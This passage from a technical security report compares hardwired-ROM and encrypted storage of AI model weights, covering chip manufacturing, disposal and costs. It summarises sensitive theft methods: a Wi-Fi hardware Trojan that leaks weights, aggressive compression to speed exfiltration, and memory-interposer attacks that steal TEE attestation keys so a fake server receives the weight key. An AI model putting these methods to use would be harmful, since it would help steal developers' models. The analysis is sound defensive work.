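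A hardwired chip with its weights only in the upper metal should resist this attack much better than ordinary logic. In Liu's design, everything up to the seventh metal layer is the same for every model, so the first plant could finish its wafers before the model exists, and the positions of the gates would contain no information about the weights. Liu and colleagues suggest stocking such wafers to save money, but they don't propose using a second plant.

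If two plants split the work, the second has to line up its wires with contacts it didn't make, and the two companies may disagree about who is at fault if a chip fails. The second plant also has to add all the remaining layers above the weights, because sending the wafers back to the first plant would give it the finished weight wiring. Older printing equipment can make the weight wiring in Liu's design, but HC1 may be harder to split. Taalas hasn't disclosed which two metal layers it changes, and if they are close to the transistors, the second plant would have to be nearly as advanced as the first.

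The second plant can read every weight from the wiring, and so can whoever makes its masks. Splitting production therefore helps an owner who trusts the second plant more than the first. A government that runs its own older chip factory might be in that position. A company that would have to hire another commercial foundry would gain much less.

### Hidden circuits that leak the weights

The plant that makes the base layers could still steal the weights by adding a hardware Trojan, a small circuit that the customer didn't order. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, built one for devices with both an AI accelerator and Wi-Fi. It connects the memory that stores the weights to the radio transmitter. The attacker never touches the device but must be within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors.

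Every Wi-Fi transmission begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The pattern is a mixture of 12 frequencies, and the Trojan uses eight of them to send one byte of the weights. It weakens a frequency by 15% to send a 1 and leaves it unchanged to send a 0. The intended receiver discards the pattern after synchronising, while the attacker's receiver measures the eight frequencies. The ordinary connection had no more errors than before at 15%, but it got worse at 20%, which might have revealed the Trojan.

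Barbaza and colleagues tested this with two programmable radio boards, one as the infected device and one as the attacker. The Trojan increased the logic in the transmitter by about 1%. They calculated that it could leak 3,105 bytes per second on a busy connection, which gives the following times for a single copy.

| Model | Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, 8-bit | Recognises handwritten digits | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds |
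| LeNet5, 32-bit | Recognises handwritten digits | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Finds objects in pictures | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Spiking network | Recognises gestures | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifies pictures | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, and one copy was enough to restore each model's full accuracy. With a signal just good enough for fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, and only the 8-bit LeNet5 avoided a sharp loss of accuracy. Taking a majority vote over nine copies reduced the errors enough for every model. Transmitting nine copies of MobileNet would take nearly 18 hours.

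The experiment is good evidence that the radio channel works, but weaker evidence that the complete attack would. The boards had no room for an AI accelerator, so the team supplied the weights from outside instead of tapping them from a running one. The models were also tiny compared with language models. Leaking HC1's 3 to 6 gigabytes of weights at the same rate would take 11 to 22 days. A card in a data centre normally has no Wi-Fi transmitter, so a Trojan there would need another way to send the weights, such as tiny delays in the chip's answers. If each token's timing carried one hidden bit, a chip as fast as HC1 could leak 3 gigabytes in about 16 days of continuous use, provided the attacker could measure the timing accurately.

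A foundry that makes every layer of a hardwired chip doesn't need a Trojan to steal the weights, because it already has the layout. Trojans matter more when a supplier works on the chip without seeing the weights. Such a supplier could be the first plant in split manufacturing, a company that sells a ready-made circuit such as the PCIe interface, or the manufacturer of an analog chip, whose owner programs the weights later. Liu's design doesn't keep the hardwired weights in any memory, so a Trojan couldn't copy them directly. It would have to feed inputs into the layers and record the outputs.

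Barbaza and colleagues consider detection very difficult, partly because the victim in their scenario has neither the design files nor a clean chip for comparison. A chip company has its design files, so it can use software to look for any path from the weights to an output, which could reveal a Trojan in a bought-in circuit. To find one added by the foundry, it would have to compare photographs of finished chips with the design, as Puschner's team did when it found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. Checking 800 mm² this way would be slow. If the platform used identical base layers, though, the company could check those layers fully once and then test only samples from later batches, without repeating the full check for every model.

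### A stolen chip still works

A graphics processor loses the weights in its memory when the power goes off, so someone who steals one would also need the weight file, and the key if the owner encrypted it. A stolen HC1 card, by contrast, still contains the whole model. It fits a slot in an ordinary server and, at 17,000 tokens per second, can produce almost 1.5 billion tokens a day.

The owner can't do much after a chip is stolen. A chip that needs no activation key works for anyone who has it, for as long as the hardware lasts, and the developer can't cut off access as it could by closing a customer's account or changing a leaked password. If the developer relied on separate software to block dangerous requests, the thief can leave that software out. The thief can also leave out any adapter the developer used to correct a flaw, because the adapter is a separate file and the chip still contains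 the uncorrected model.

Larger systems are harder to steal and use. The 16 chips in Liu's design together draw about 5 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, and no single chip can run the model. The embedding tables are in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so a thief would also need a file containing them. This gives the owner some protection, but only if the file isn't stored unencrypted on a disk in the same rack.

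### Rejected dies, spares and disposal

The working chips may be fewer than half of the copies that the foundry makes. A standard estimate of the share of dies without a defect is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ is the average number of defects per unit of area. HC1 has an area of 8.15 cm². With one defect per 10 cm², which is an assumption and not a figure from Taalas or TSMC, only 44% of the dies would have none. Roughly 60 whole dies of this size fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 33 defective ones. Some designs include spare circuits that can rescue a defective die, and a few wrong weights may not matter, so the number of rejects could be much lower.

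A thief with a microscope can learn nearly as much from a rejected chip as from a working one. A speck of dust that ruins one circuit leaves almost all the weights readable, and the thief can usually read the missing ones from a second reject, whose defect will be somewhere else. A factory that makes hardwired chips for a secret model therefore can't treat rejects as ordinary scrap. It has to count and guard every die from the moment the weight layers go on, and destroy the rejects under supervision. The same applies to test wafers and to any extra wafers that a dishonest foundry might run with the same masks.

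Spare and faulty cards need similar care. A spare graphics processor in a storeroom contains no weights, but a spare hardwired card contains the complete model, and so does a faulty card on its way back to the manufacturer. Staff at a data centre with thousands of cards might assume a missing card is away for repair unless they track each serial number.

The owner of a mask-ROM chip can't erase it, so they have to physically destroy it at the end of its life. Breaking it into pieces may not be enough. The US National Security Agency requires solid-state storage devices to be reduced to pieces no more than 2 mm across. If HC1's weights fill half the die, a piece of that size could still hold about 78 million of them. Putting roughly 100 such pieces in the right order would be laborious, but a thief with fragments of several identical chips could use the overlaps between them to work out the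 order. Grinding the dies to fine powder or melting them removes this risk and costs little compared with the chips.

Foundries often keep the masks and layout files after a production run so that customers can order more chips. A foundry may therefore still have 160 masks in storage and a layout file in its archive after the owner has destroyed every card. The original contract should specify when the foundry must destroy them and how it will prove that it has.

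## Comparing hardwired weights with encrypted weights

Retiring a model is much easier if its weights are in an encrypted file. The owner destroys the key, and every encrypted copy becomes useless, including any in forgotten backups. But no computer can multiply by encrypted numbers fast enough to run a large model, so the operator has to decrypt the weights first. Attackers therefore usually go after the key or the decrypted weights rather than trying to break the encryption.

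### Encryption at rest and in use

Encryption protects the weights while they are stored. The usual algorithm, AES, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible 256-bit keys, so someone who steals a disk without its key gets nothing usable, however much money they have. The protection ends when the host decrypts the file. An intruder who controls the host can wait until then and copy the decrypted weights.

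An intruder who has reached readable weights on a server still has to smuggle them out over the network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how compressing the model helps them do this. A thief can compress it far more than an operator would, because they can repair it later with further training. When the researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, to 1.15 bits per weight and then trained it on about a billion tokens, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6%.

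By one estimate, thieves could compress models to be 16 to 100 times smaller. Sending a two-terabyte model over a one-megabit-per-second link would then take 12 days or less instead of 185. If the owner has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected rises from 16% to at least 89%.

A TEE protects the weights in use as well. With a modern accelerator, it works roughly like this:

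1. The server's processor runs the model's software in a confidential virtual machine, and encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never gets.
2. The processor and the accelerator each produce attestation evidence that they are genuine and correctly configured.
3. The developer checks the evidence and sends the key for the weights.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator over a link with its own encryption.
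5. The accelerator keeps the weights in its memory and multiplies by them.

An intruder who takes over the host's operating system then sees only ciphertext. But anyone who can fake the attestation evidence will receive the key.

### What accelerators leave readable

Nvidia's accelerators differ in how much they encrypt when an operator switches confidential computing on.

| Nvidia product | Link to the processor | Links between accelerators | Accelerator's own memory |
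|---|---|---|---|
| One Hopper accelerator (such as the H100) | Encrypted | Not used | Readable |
| Eight Hopper accelerators together | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Readable |
| Blackwell B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably readable, but sources disagree |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Not used | Encrypted |

Most of these entries come from release notes that Nvidia (2025) published in August, when each virtual machine could use only one B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that join several Blackwell accelerators and encrypt the links between them.

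The disagreement is about whether the B200 encrypts its high-bandwidth memory, where the weights are stored nearly all the time. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves this memory unprotected and its Blackwell successor encrypts it. *CloakLM* says that Blackwell keeps the weights there in plaintext, because decrypting them at every access would be too slow, and uses access controls to restrict which software may read the memory. Nvidia's notes fit *CloakLM*'s description better, since they mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200.

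This difference between products makes some sense, because the RTX PRO 6000 has its memory chips outside the processor's package, where a probe can reach the connections, whereas high-bandwidth memory sits inside the package. Chugh, an engineer who blogs about confidential computing, quotes Nvidia's view that such memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools", but a state laboratory has other tools. Nvidia advertises confidential computing across a full rack for its newer Vera Rubin systems, and a buyer should ask whether that includes encrypting the memory's contents.

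Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how Nvidia's system works because it is proprietary and complex. They found that the driver encrypts the messages it sends to the accelerator but not all the bookkeeping data around them. That doesn't expose weights directly, but it gives an attacker more information than the design suggests.

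Many operators don't use these protections. *CloakLM* puts the added delay at about 10 to 20% and concludes that most inference runs without confidential computing. For those operators, "encrypted weights" means only that the weight file is encrypted.

### Attacks on encrypted server memory

A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or alter the signals. Two research teams published three interposer attacks on TEEs in 2025. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only records signals. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, which lets an attacker read and change protected data. TEE.fail, a later attack from the WireTap team, extends WireTap's approach to DDR5, the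 current type of server memory.

All three attacks were inexpensive. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

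The table also includes a 2026 attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Memory slots of a DDR4 server | Up to about $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | Memory slots of a DDR4 server | Under €50, according to KU Leuven | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
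| TEE.fail | Memory slots of a DDR5 server, and a modified operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel systems; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| EPYC Milan attack | Software only | None | The secret seed behind the processor's attestation key |

The interposer attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An eavesdropper who sees ciphertext A, then B, then A again at one address knows that the first and third values were equal, without knowing what they were.

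That can be enough to find a key. Software that signs a message often looks up numbers in a small table, and the bits of a secret number determine which entry it uses. The attacker first records what each entry looks like when encrypted, then watches which ciphertexts appear during the signature. If the table has 16 entries, each lookup reveals 4 bits of the secret, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit secret. Chuang and colleagues got Intel's attestation key by observing only one signing operation, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes about three minutes.

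This method works less well on weights, because AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. That is enough for 32 weights of 4 bits each, which have far too many possible combinations to record. Encrypted memory may still leak weights through patterns in the ciphertext. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights this way. An attacker with an attestation key can get the weights more easily by running an unprotected computer that passes for a genuine TEE. The developer will then send that computer the key to the weights.

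Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application's workload without TEE protection while the checks still passed. They didn't steal a developer's secret model, but the developer's own key server would perform the step they left out.

No fix is expected for existing processors. Intel's older SGX for consumer chips varied the encryption at every write, which prevented the attack. Server versions dropped this to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both treat physical attacks as outside the scope of their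 products' protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Developers can instead send keys only to specific processors they know are in guarded buildings. This works if they trust whoever guards the building. A developer with its own data centre is therefore much less exposed to interposers than one that rents servers from a stranger.

Guards don't help against the EPYC Milan attack, because it needs no physical access. The attacker first runs code on the small security processor inside the AMD chip, then reads the secret seed through a flaw in the circuit that controls the chip's fuses. This matters for the comparison with hardwired chips because a remote intruder can run software, even though they can't install an interposer.

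### Two attempts to protect the readable copy

On some small devices, an attacker with administrator rights can steal weights without exploiting a security flaw or using special equipment. *Tessera* describes a test of this on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a board whose processor and accelerator share one memory. The attacker used standard system interfaces to locate the weights in memory and then read them out. The copies of three small models, two for images and one for language, matched the originals byte for byte. Encrypting the files on disk would not have prevented the theft, because the attacker read the weights from memory.

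*Tessera* proposes decrypting the weights only after they leave the shared memory. Decryption would normally slow the accelerator, but most of the work can happen while it waits for data. The decryption engine uses the key and the memory address to compute a stream of random-looking bits, then combines them with the ciphertext when it arrives. In tests on three platforms, computing the bits took 4 to 17 nanoseconds and fetching the data took 39 to 72. The design should therefore reach about 98% of the memory's theoretical speed.

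Because the bits depend on the address, an attacker who makes ciphertext appear at a different address gets nonsense. The design also erases readable weights from the accelerator's internal memory whenever another program takes over. This erasure should take 5 to 10 microseconds. Nobody has built the design in silicon, the timings come from ordinary processors used in place of the engine, and the threat model excludes attackers who open the chip.

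*CloakLM* deals with data-centre accelerators and leaves the weights unencrypted. Its premise is that model software usually stores weights in long, regular blocks and reads them in the same order for every token. An attacker with a raw copy of the memory can use that regularity to work out where each layer begins and how large its tables are. The paper cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a network without loss just by recording traffic on the PCIe bus.

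To prevent this, *CloakLM* limits how fast data can leave over the PCIe bus, shuffles weights within and between layers, and scatters them across the accelerator's physical memory. Someone who has a raw copy without the map of the new arrangement can't tell where each weight belongs. The model's own software has the map and runs at close to normal speed.

The map works somewhat like a key but protects the weights less well than encryption. The weight values are still readable, so an attacker can look for pieces that fit together, and anyone who controls the operating system can read the map. *CloakLM* describes its goal as making theft harder rather than keeping the weights secret. The method suits an operator who can't use a TEE on every machine and worries more about other users of the same hardware than about the host.

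### A short secret or a permanent one

Encryption lets an owner protect a 32-byte key instead of half a terabyte of weights. The owner can keep the key in an HSM, replace it after a suspected leak, and wipe it almost instantly when a sensor detects tampering, without having to erase the ciphertext. Wiping the key, or zeroization, is therefore a very good defence for encrypted weights, provided the device also clears any readable copy of the weights from its working memory.

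Hardwiring permanently stores all of a model's weights in every chip. An owner with 10,000 cards has 10,000 copies of the model, and can't change or erase the weights in a stolen card. If readout is too expensive now, the thief can keep the chip until microscopes get faster.

A disadvantage of a short secret is that it's easy to carry away. A 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, while two terabytes of weights would take months. Replacing the key also doesn't stop a thief who already has the old key and a copy of the old file. But the thief needs both, and the owner can keep them in different places, whereas someone who steals a hardwired chip needs nothing else to have the weights.

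### Four attackers compared

The table compares a hardwired chip that has no added key to the two ways of using encryption. The comparison is for a TEE that is switched on and up to date.

| Attacker | Encrypted file, no TEE | Encrypted file with TEE | Hardwired chip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Copies the weights after the host decrypts them | Needs a flaw in the TEE or in the software inside it | Finds no file and no bulk-read command | Tested for encryption; argument for hardwiring |
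| Insider | Can take the master file, or copy weights from a server | Can take the master file, or attack a server with an interposer | Can take the master file, the layout file, a die or a card | TEE attacks tested; the rest is argument from similar thefts |
| Thief with the hardware | Gets nothing usable without the key | Gets nothing usable without the key | Gets a working model, and perhaps an exact copy | Encryption well tested; ROM readout tested only on small memories |
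| State laboratory | Gets nothing from a disk alone, but everything from a running server | May extract keys or weights from a running server | Can probably get an exact copy from a few chips | Mostly argument |

#### Remote intruder

Hardwiring protects weights best against remote intruders. On a server without a TEE, an intruder with full control of the host can take the weights, as the Jetson test confirmed for one kind of device. A TEE blocks this, but TEEs are complicated, researchers keep finding flaws in them, and the EPYC Milan attack shows that software alone can sometimes break one. A hardwired chip offers a stronger guarantee than the absence of known flaws, because it has no command or circuit for reading out its weights.

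The guarantee covers only the weights in the wiring, so adapters and embedding tables still need encryption. It fails if the host can reach a working test port or sees the numbers that pass between layers, as it does in Li's design. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to use the host to copy a hardwired chip's weights.

#### Insider

The choice between hardwired and encrypted weights doesn't affect the risk of theft by an insider at the developer, because the master file exists either way. Encryption is safer during chip manufacturing, because only hardwired weights have to be shared with mask makers and a foundry.

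Which approach better protects weights from a data-centre technician depends on the technician's job. A system administrator can copy weights from a server without a TEE but not from a hardwired card. Someone who replaces broken hardware can take a hardwired card, whereas attacking a TEE would require installing an interposer in a running server and changing its operating system. It isn't unusual for a technician to have either physical or administrator access, but few would have both without anyone noticing.

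#### Thief with the hardware

Encryption clearly protects weights better than hardwiring does when the hardware is stolen. A stolen encrypted disk is useless without its key, and accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes off. *YAVIN* (2026) lists cold-boot extraction, in which a thief reads memory before its contents fade, among the dangers to unencrypted data, but the thief must reach a machine that was running moments before.

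A stolen TEE server could be more useful, because the thief has unlimited time to extract its attestation key. The thief would still have to get the developer's key server to send the weights, and the developer can block that machine as soon as someone reports it missing. The owner of a stolen hardwired card can't block it this way, so the thief can use it immediately or pay for a readout, which might cost from $23,000 to $3 million for a chip like HC1.

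#### State laboratory

How well encryption protects weights from a state depends mostly on whether the machine is running. If the server is off and its disk is encrypted, even the best laboratory can read only ciphertext from it, so the state has to get the key by hacking or from an insider. A running server has readable weights in its high-bandwidth memory. *CloakLM* considers it possible to recover them by hardware probing even with confidential computing on, although none of the experiments above did so on a data-centre accelerator.

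The state has the same opportunity to read the weights from a hardwired chip whether or not the chip is running. Published imaging experiments suggest that a few chips and an OC4 budget would be enough to read the weights from a chip like HC1. This is an estimate, because the experiments covered tiny areas compared with a whole chip.

### Scrambling the ROM under a key

A designer could try to combine the two approaches by storing the weights in the ROM in encrypted form. For each weight $w$, the factory would store

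$$c = w \oplus k$$

Here $k$ is a few bits from a long stream that the chip computes from a secret key, and ⊕ means flipping each bit of $w$ where $k$ has a 1. If the weight is 6 (0110) and the key bits are 1011, the ROM contains 1101, which is 13. When the chip reads the weight, it flips the same bits again to recover the 6. Someone with a perfect photograph of the ROM gets 13 instead of the real weight.

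The key bits must differ from one position to the next. A weight of 0 leaves $k$ itself in the ROM, and trained models contain many zeros, so an attacker would soon spot a repeating pattern. *Tessera* proves this weakness for encrypted weights in memory and avoids it by deriving the bits from the address, which could also be done in a ROM.

The developer could solve much of the manufacturing problem by encrypting the weights before sending them out. The mask maker and the foundry would never receive the readable model, and the rejected dies and archived layout files would contain only ciphertext. Encryption would also provide a substitute for erasing a ROM, which can't otherwise be erased. The owner could send the key at every start-up and have the chip hold it only in SRAM, so that a power cut or a tamper sensor would wipe the key and leave the weights unreadable.

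Encryption would reduce the secret to a short key that can be erased, but it has two drawbacks. All chips made from the same masks contain the same ciphertext, so they all need the same key, and a thief who extracts it from one running chip can decrypt the weights in photographs of any other. The owner also can't change the key without paying for new masks.

The other drawback is speed. HC1 uses its 3 gigabytes or more of weights for every token and produces 17,000 tokens per second, so it would have to decrypt at least 51 terabytes per second. An AES engine that processes one 16-byte block per cycle at 1 GHz decrypts 16 gigabytes per second, so the chip would need about 3,200 engines. A slower chip that read Llama-2-7B from an ordinary ROM at 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per second would need five.

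Even that assumes the chip has a place for a decoder between storage and arithmetic. The designs from Liu and Li have no such place, and Taalas's may not either. *YAVIN* describes a similar conflict for memory chips that do their own computing, which can't work on data that only the processor can decrypt. Such a chip could use a key to shuffle its inputs instead, but Huang's analog experiments showed that a half-correct key can restore too much accuracy.

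Nobody seems to have published a test of keyed scrambling on a ROM that holds a language model. The encryption itself would be sound, but it is uncertain how much chip area it would take up and whether an attacker with a running chip could find the key by measuring the chip's power use. Engineers have more experience preventing this kind of attack on AES than on neural networks.

### Requiring an activation key

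An activation key prevents a stolen chip from running but does not change how the chip stores the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a general form of this called offline licensing, in which a chip operates only if it has a valid cryptographic licence. The paper presents offline licensing as a way for governments and developers to enforce safety rules on AI chips, but it could also disable stolen hardware.

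The manufacturer might give each hardwired chip its own identity and a way to check the owner's signature. The owner would then sign a licence for that one chip, good for perhaps a billion tokens. The chip would count the tokens it produces and stop at the limit. If someone stole the chip, the owner wouldn't sign another licence, so at HC1's speed the thief would have at most about 16 hours of use left.

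Licensing is a useful defence against people who want to run or resell a stolen card. It does not stop someone from reading the weights with a microscope, because they are just as readable in a chip that refuses to start. A thief may also be able to use fault injection to make the chip skip the licence check. O'Gara and colleagues say that licensing needs strong protection against tampering, potentially enough to withstand attacks by states, and list this among the open problems.

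If a chip merely checks a key, an attacker who bypasses the check has a working chip. A key that the chip needs to unscramble its weights is much harder to get around, because without the unscrambling the chip multiplies by the wrong numbers.

### Keeping part of the model erasable

If a designer can't scramble the whole model, they could leave a small essential part out of the ROM and keep it in SRAM. The owner would send that part, encrypted, at every start-up. For an 8-billion-weight model, leaving out 1% would mean sending 80 million weights, or 40 megabytes at 4 bits each. Without them, a stolen chip or a perfect copy of its ROM would produce nonsense. The protection depends on how hard it is to reconstruct the missing 1%.

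Zhang, Gong and colleagues studied a closely related question in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024). To save time, several earlier designs for phones and similar devices used a TEE to protect only the supposedly sensitive parts of a network and ran the rest on an exposed graphics processor. The team attacked these designs and found them less safe than their designers had believed. The best choice of what to protect also differed between models and datasets, so there was no reliable rule for making it.

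Some missing parts would be particularly easy to replace. Suppose the thief lacks only the final table and once had access to a service that returned the model's full scores. They can run the text they sent to the service through the stolen layers to calculate the table's inputs, then use the returned scores as the matching outputs and solve linear equations for the table's weights. If the service returned only words, the thief would have to train a replacement for the table, but not for the rest of the model.

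Experiments on damaged models suggest that such training can take little compute. Brown and colleagues restored their heavily compressed model with about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used to train it. A model given the same training from random weights performed no better than chance, so nearly all the restored model's ability came from what was left of the original. A thief with 99% of the weights intact might have an even better starting point. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a billion tokens takes roughly 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or about 33 hours on one accelerator that performs 400 trillion operations per second.

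That is an argument by analogy, because the analog experiments made every weight slightly wrong, while a thief would be missing some weights entirely. A designer could make reconstruction harder by spreading the missing weights across all layers. But a small adapter recovered much of Llama's lost accuracy in the analog experiments, which suggests that new weights can often make up for old ones without matching them. An owner should expect the erasable part to delay a thief's use of the chip by days or weeks, and shouldn't count on it against anyone who can train models.

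Zhang and colleagues had more success when they decided what to protect before training. They started with a public model, left it exposed, and trained small private additions that ran inside the TEE. In their tests, this was as secure as protecting the entire network, because the exposed part contained nothing private.

The same division would suit a hardwired chip for a company that adapts an open model to its own data. The ROM would hold the public weights, and an adapter in SRAM would hold everything the company wants to keep secret. With a rank of 16 in every table, an adapter for 8 billion weights has about 62 million numbers, which take up 125 megabytes at 16 bits each. Anyone who stole the card would get only the public weights, which are already available to download. A developer whose main weights are secret can't divide its model this way, because those weights have to go into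 the ROM.

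## Deciding which models can be frozen in silicon

Weights in a ROM also stay fixed for the life of the chip. The choice of model therefore matters about as much as the choice of chip, because some models can go years without a correction while others need one within weeks of release.

### Why training can't happen on a hardwired chip

Training makes a very large number of small changes to the weights. At each step, software runs the model on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

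$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,g$$

Here $g$ is the calculated slope for that weight and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $w = 0.8$, $g = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the new weight is 0.7995. A long training run may update the weight hundreds of thousands of times, which is impossible if the wiring fixes it at 0.8.

Hardwiring can protect a model only after training, because nobody can order the chip's masks until then. By that point, many copies of the weights already exist. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights, because a hardware fault could otherwise destroy weeks of work.

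Even an adapter usually has to be trained on other hardware. The training software calculates how an adapter in an early layer affects the final error by working backwards through the later layers, multiplying by each table of weights with its rows and columns swapped. A chip built only for inference has no circuits for this. The developer therefore has to train the adapter on ordinary accelerators that hold the main weights in readable form, which exposes those weights again each time a new adapter is trained.

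Analog arrays are rewritable, so in principle a model could be trained directly on them. According to Li, resistive and phase-change cells last for between a million and a billion writes. A training run of a million steps would wear out cells at the low end of that range even with one write per step, and adjusting a cell usually takes several pulses.

Precision is a bigger obstacle. If a cell's levels are 0.1 apart, it can't store a change from 0.8 to 0.7995, and 200 such changes would have to add up to move it by one level. A designer can add up the small changes in digital memory and rewrite the cell when they reach a full level, but then the digital memory holds part of the weights and needs its own protection.

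*PRIMAL* (2026), a design for an analog inference chip, programs its resistive cells only once for each base model and keeps the adapters in SRAM, which is much faster to rewrite. So rewritable arrays let the owner change models without manufacturing new chips, but training still happens outside the chip.

### What a new version costs

Taalas says it needs two months to turn a model it has never seen into hardware, but accounts differ on what the two months cover. The Next Platform reports that they run from finished weights to working cards. SiliconANGLE describes them as the tape-out time, which normally covers preparing a design for the foundry, so manufacturing would take additional time. Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1* says tape-out and verification normally take several months, and expects that going much faster would cost extra.

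Taalas announced HC1, which hardwires Llama 3.1, 19 months after Meta released the model in July 2024. But Taalas also had to design the whole platform, so later models on the same platform will be a fairer test of how long it takes to turn a model into a chip.

Liu and colleagues give more detailed estimates, though for chips that nobody has built. The first version of their 120-billion-weight system would cost $184 million, including about $65 million for masks. The rest covers wafers, packaging, testing, design tools and licences for ready-made circuits. A re-spin with new weights for the same architecture would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for masks. A model with more layers or wider tables might need a new base design, and they leave such changes to future work.

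For a model with a trillion weights, scaling everything up in proportion gives about 133 chips and $370 million per re-spin. The first version doesn't scale like that. In proportion it would cost $1.5 billion, but Liu and colleagues estimate only $462 million for Kimi K2, an open model of about that size. Their figures for the larger models roughly fit a simple formula, with the cost $C$ in millions of dollars and the number of weights $n$ in billions:

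$$C \approx 147 + 0.31\,n$$

The formula puts the cost of a first version at $147 million plus $0.31 million per billion weights. The fixed $147 million matches the shared masks and other costs of the 120-billion-weight system, and the $0.31 million covers the weight-carrying masks. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, the formula gives $355 million, close to the published estimate of $353 million. A re-spin avoids most of the fixed cost but still needs every weight-carrying mask. Those masks alone would cost about $310 million for a trillion weights, so the proportional estimate of $370 million is reasonable for a re-spin but too low for a first version.

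It still does not address how to make 133 chips work together. The 16-chip design connects each chip directly to every other chip in its row and column. Liu and colleagues leave extremely large models to future work.

Taalas might be able to do this for much less, but it hasn't published a price. Liu's figures imply about $231,000 per mask, so if Taalas needed only two new masks for each of the 50 chips in a trillion-weight system, the 100 masks would cost about $23 million. Fine wiring can take several masks per layer, so the total could be a few times higher.

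Whether freezing a model saves money depends on how many graphics processors the chips replace. Liu and colleagues compare a rack of eight systems with 10,000 H100s over three years. They estimate $275 million for the rack, including two re-spins, and $530 million for the H100s, or about $53,000 each. The rack therefore has to replace about 5,200 H100s to pay for itself. At its claimed output of two million tokens per second, that is 385 tokens per second for each H100 replaced. An H100 serving many users at once can probably beat that, so the saving is doubtful. The H100s can also run next year's model, while the old hardwired chips become waste that the owner has to destroy securely.

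### How long a model stays in use

Part of a hardwired model's working life passes while its chips are being manufactured. In the table, the developer is assumed to order the chips on the day it releases the model, and the cost of one re-spin is spread over the months that remain after manufacturing.

| Developer retires the model after | Months left if chips take 2 months | Months left if chips take 6 months | Cost per month, 120 billion weights, 2-month wait | Cost per month, 1 trillion weights, 2-month wait |
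|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 0 | $11 million | $93 million |
| 1 year | 10 | 6 | $4.4 million | $37 million |
| 2 years | 22 | 18 | $2.0 million | $17 million |
| 3 years | 34 | 30 | $1.3 million | $11 million |

The Next Web's *'No one-size-fits-all'* reports that a new chip would take six months without Taalas's two-layer shortcut, and that new models now arrive almost monthly. Li also concedes that fast releases challenge the idea of updating a chip every one or two years, citing Llama 3.1, which followed Llama 3 after three months. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a production model such as GPT-4 lasts three years and gets new weights every year.

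A model can lose its lead long before its developer retires it, so these claims conflict less than they seem to. Customers who have tested a product with one model may not want to switch. The Next Platform cites the complaints when OpenAI moved its users to GPT-5, and gives this attachment to a particular model as a reason to order hardwired chips in large numbers. It also said in February 2026 that major releases were getting further apart, which is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's account from August.

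Google considered a chip with the weights of one Gemini version built in, but dropped the idea because the chip would have become outdated too quickly, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*, which relies on reporting by The Information. The replacement, planned for 2028, fixes parts of the architecture but still loads its weights. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Google rejected built-in weights even though it designs both its models and its chips and wouldn't have had to show its weights to an outside chip designer.

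The balance could shift if progress slows. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* suggests that new laws or the industry's wish to slow down could keep a model current for longer.

The delay also weakens the protection against theft. A model's weights are usually worth most to a thief soon after release, when few other models can match it. During those months the hardwired chips are still being manufactured, so the model runs on ordinary servers from a file that can be stolen.

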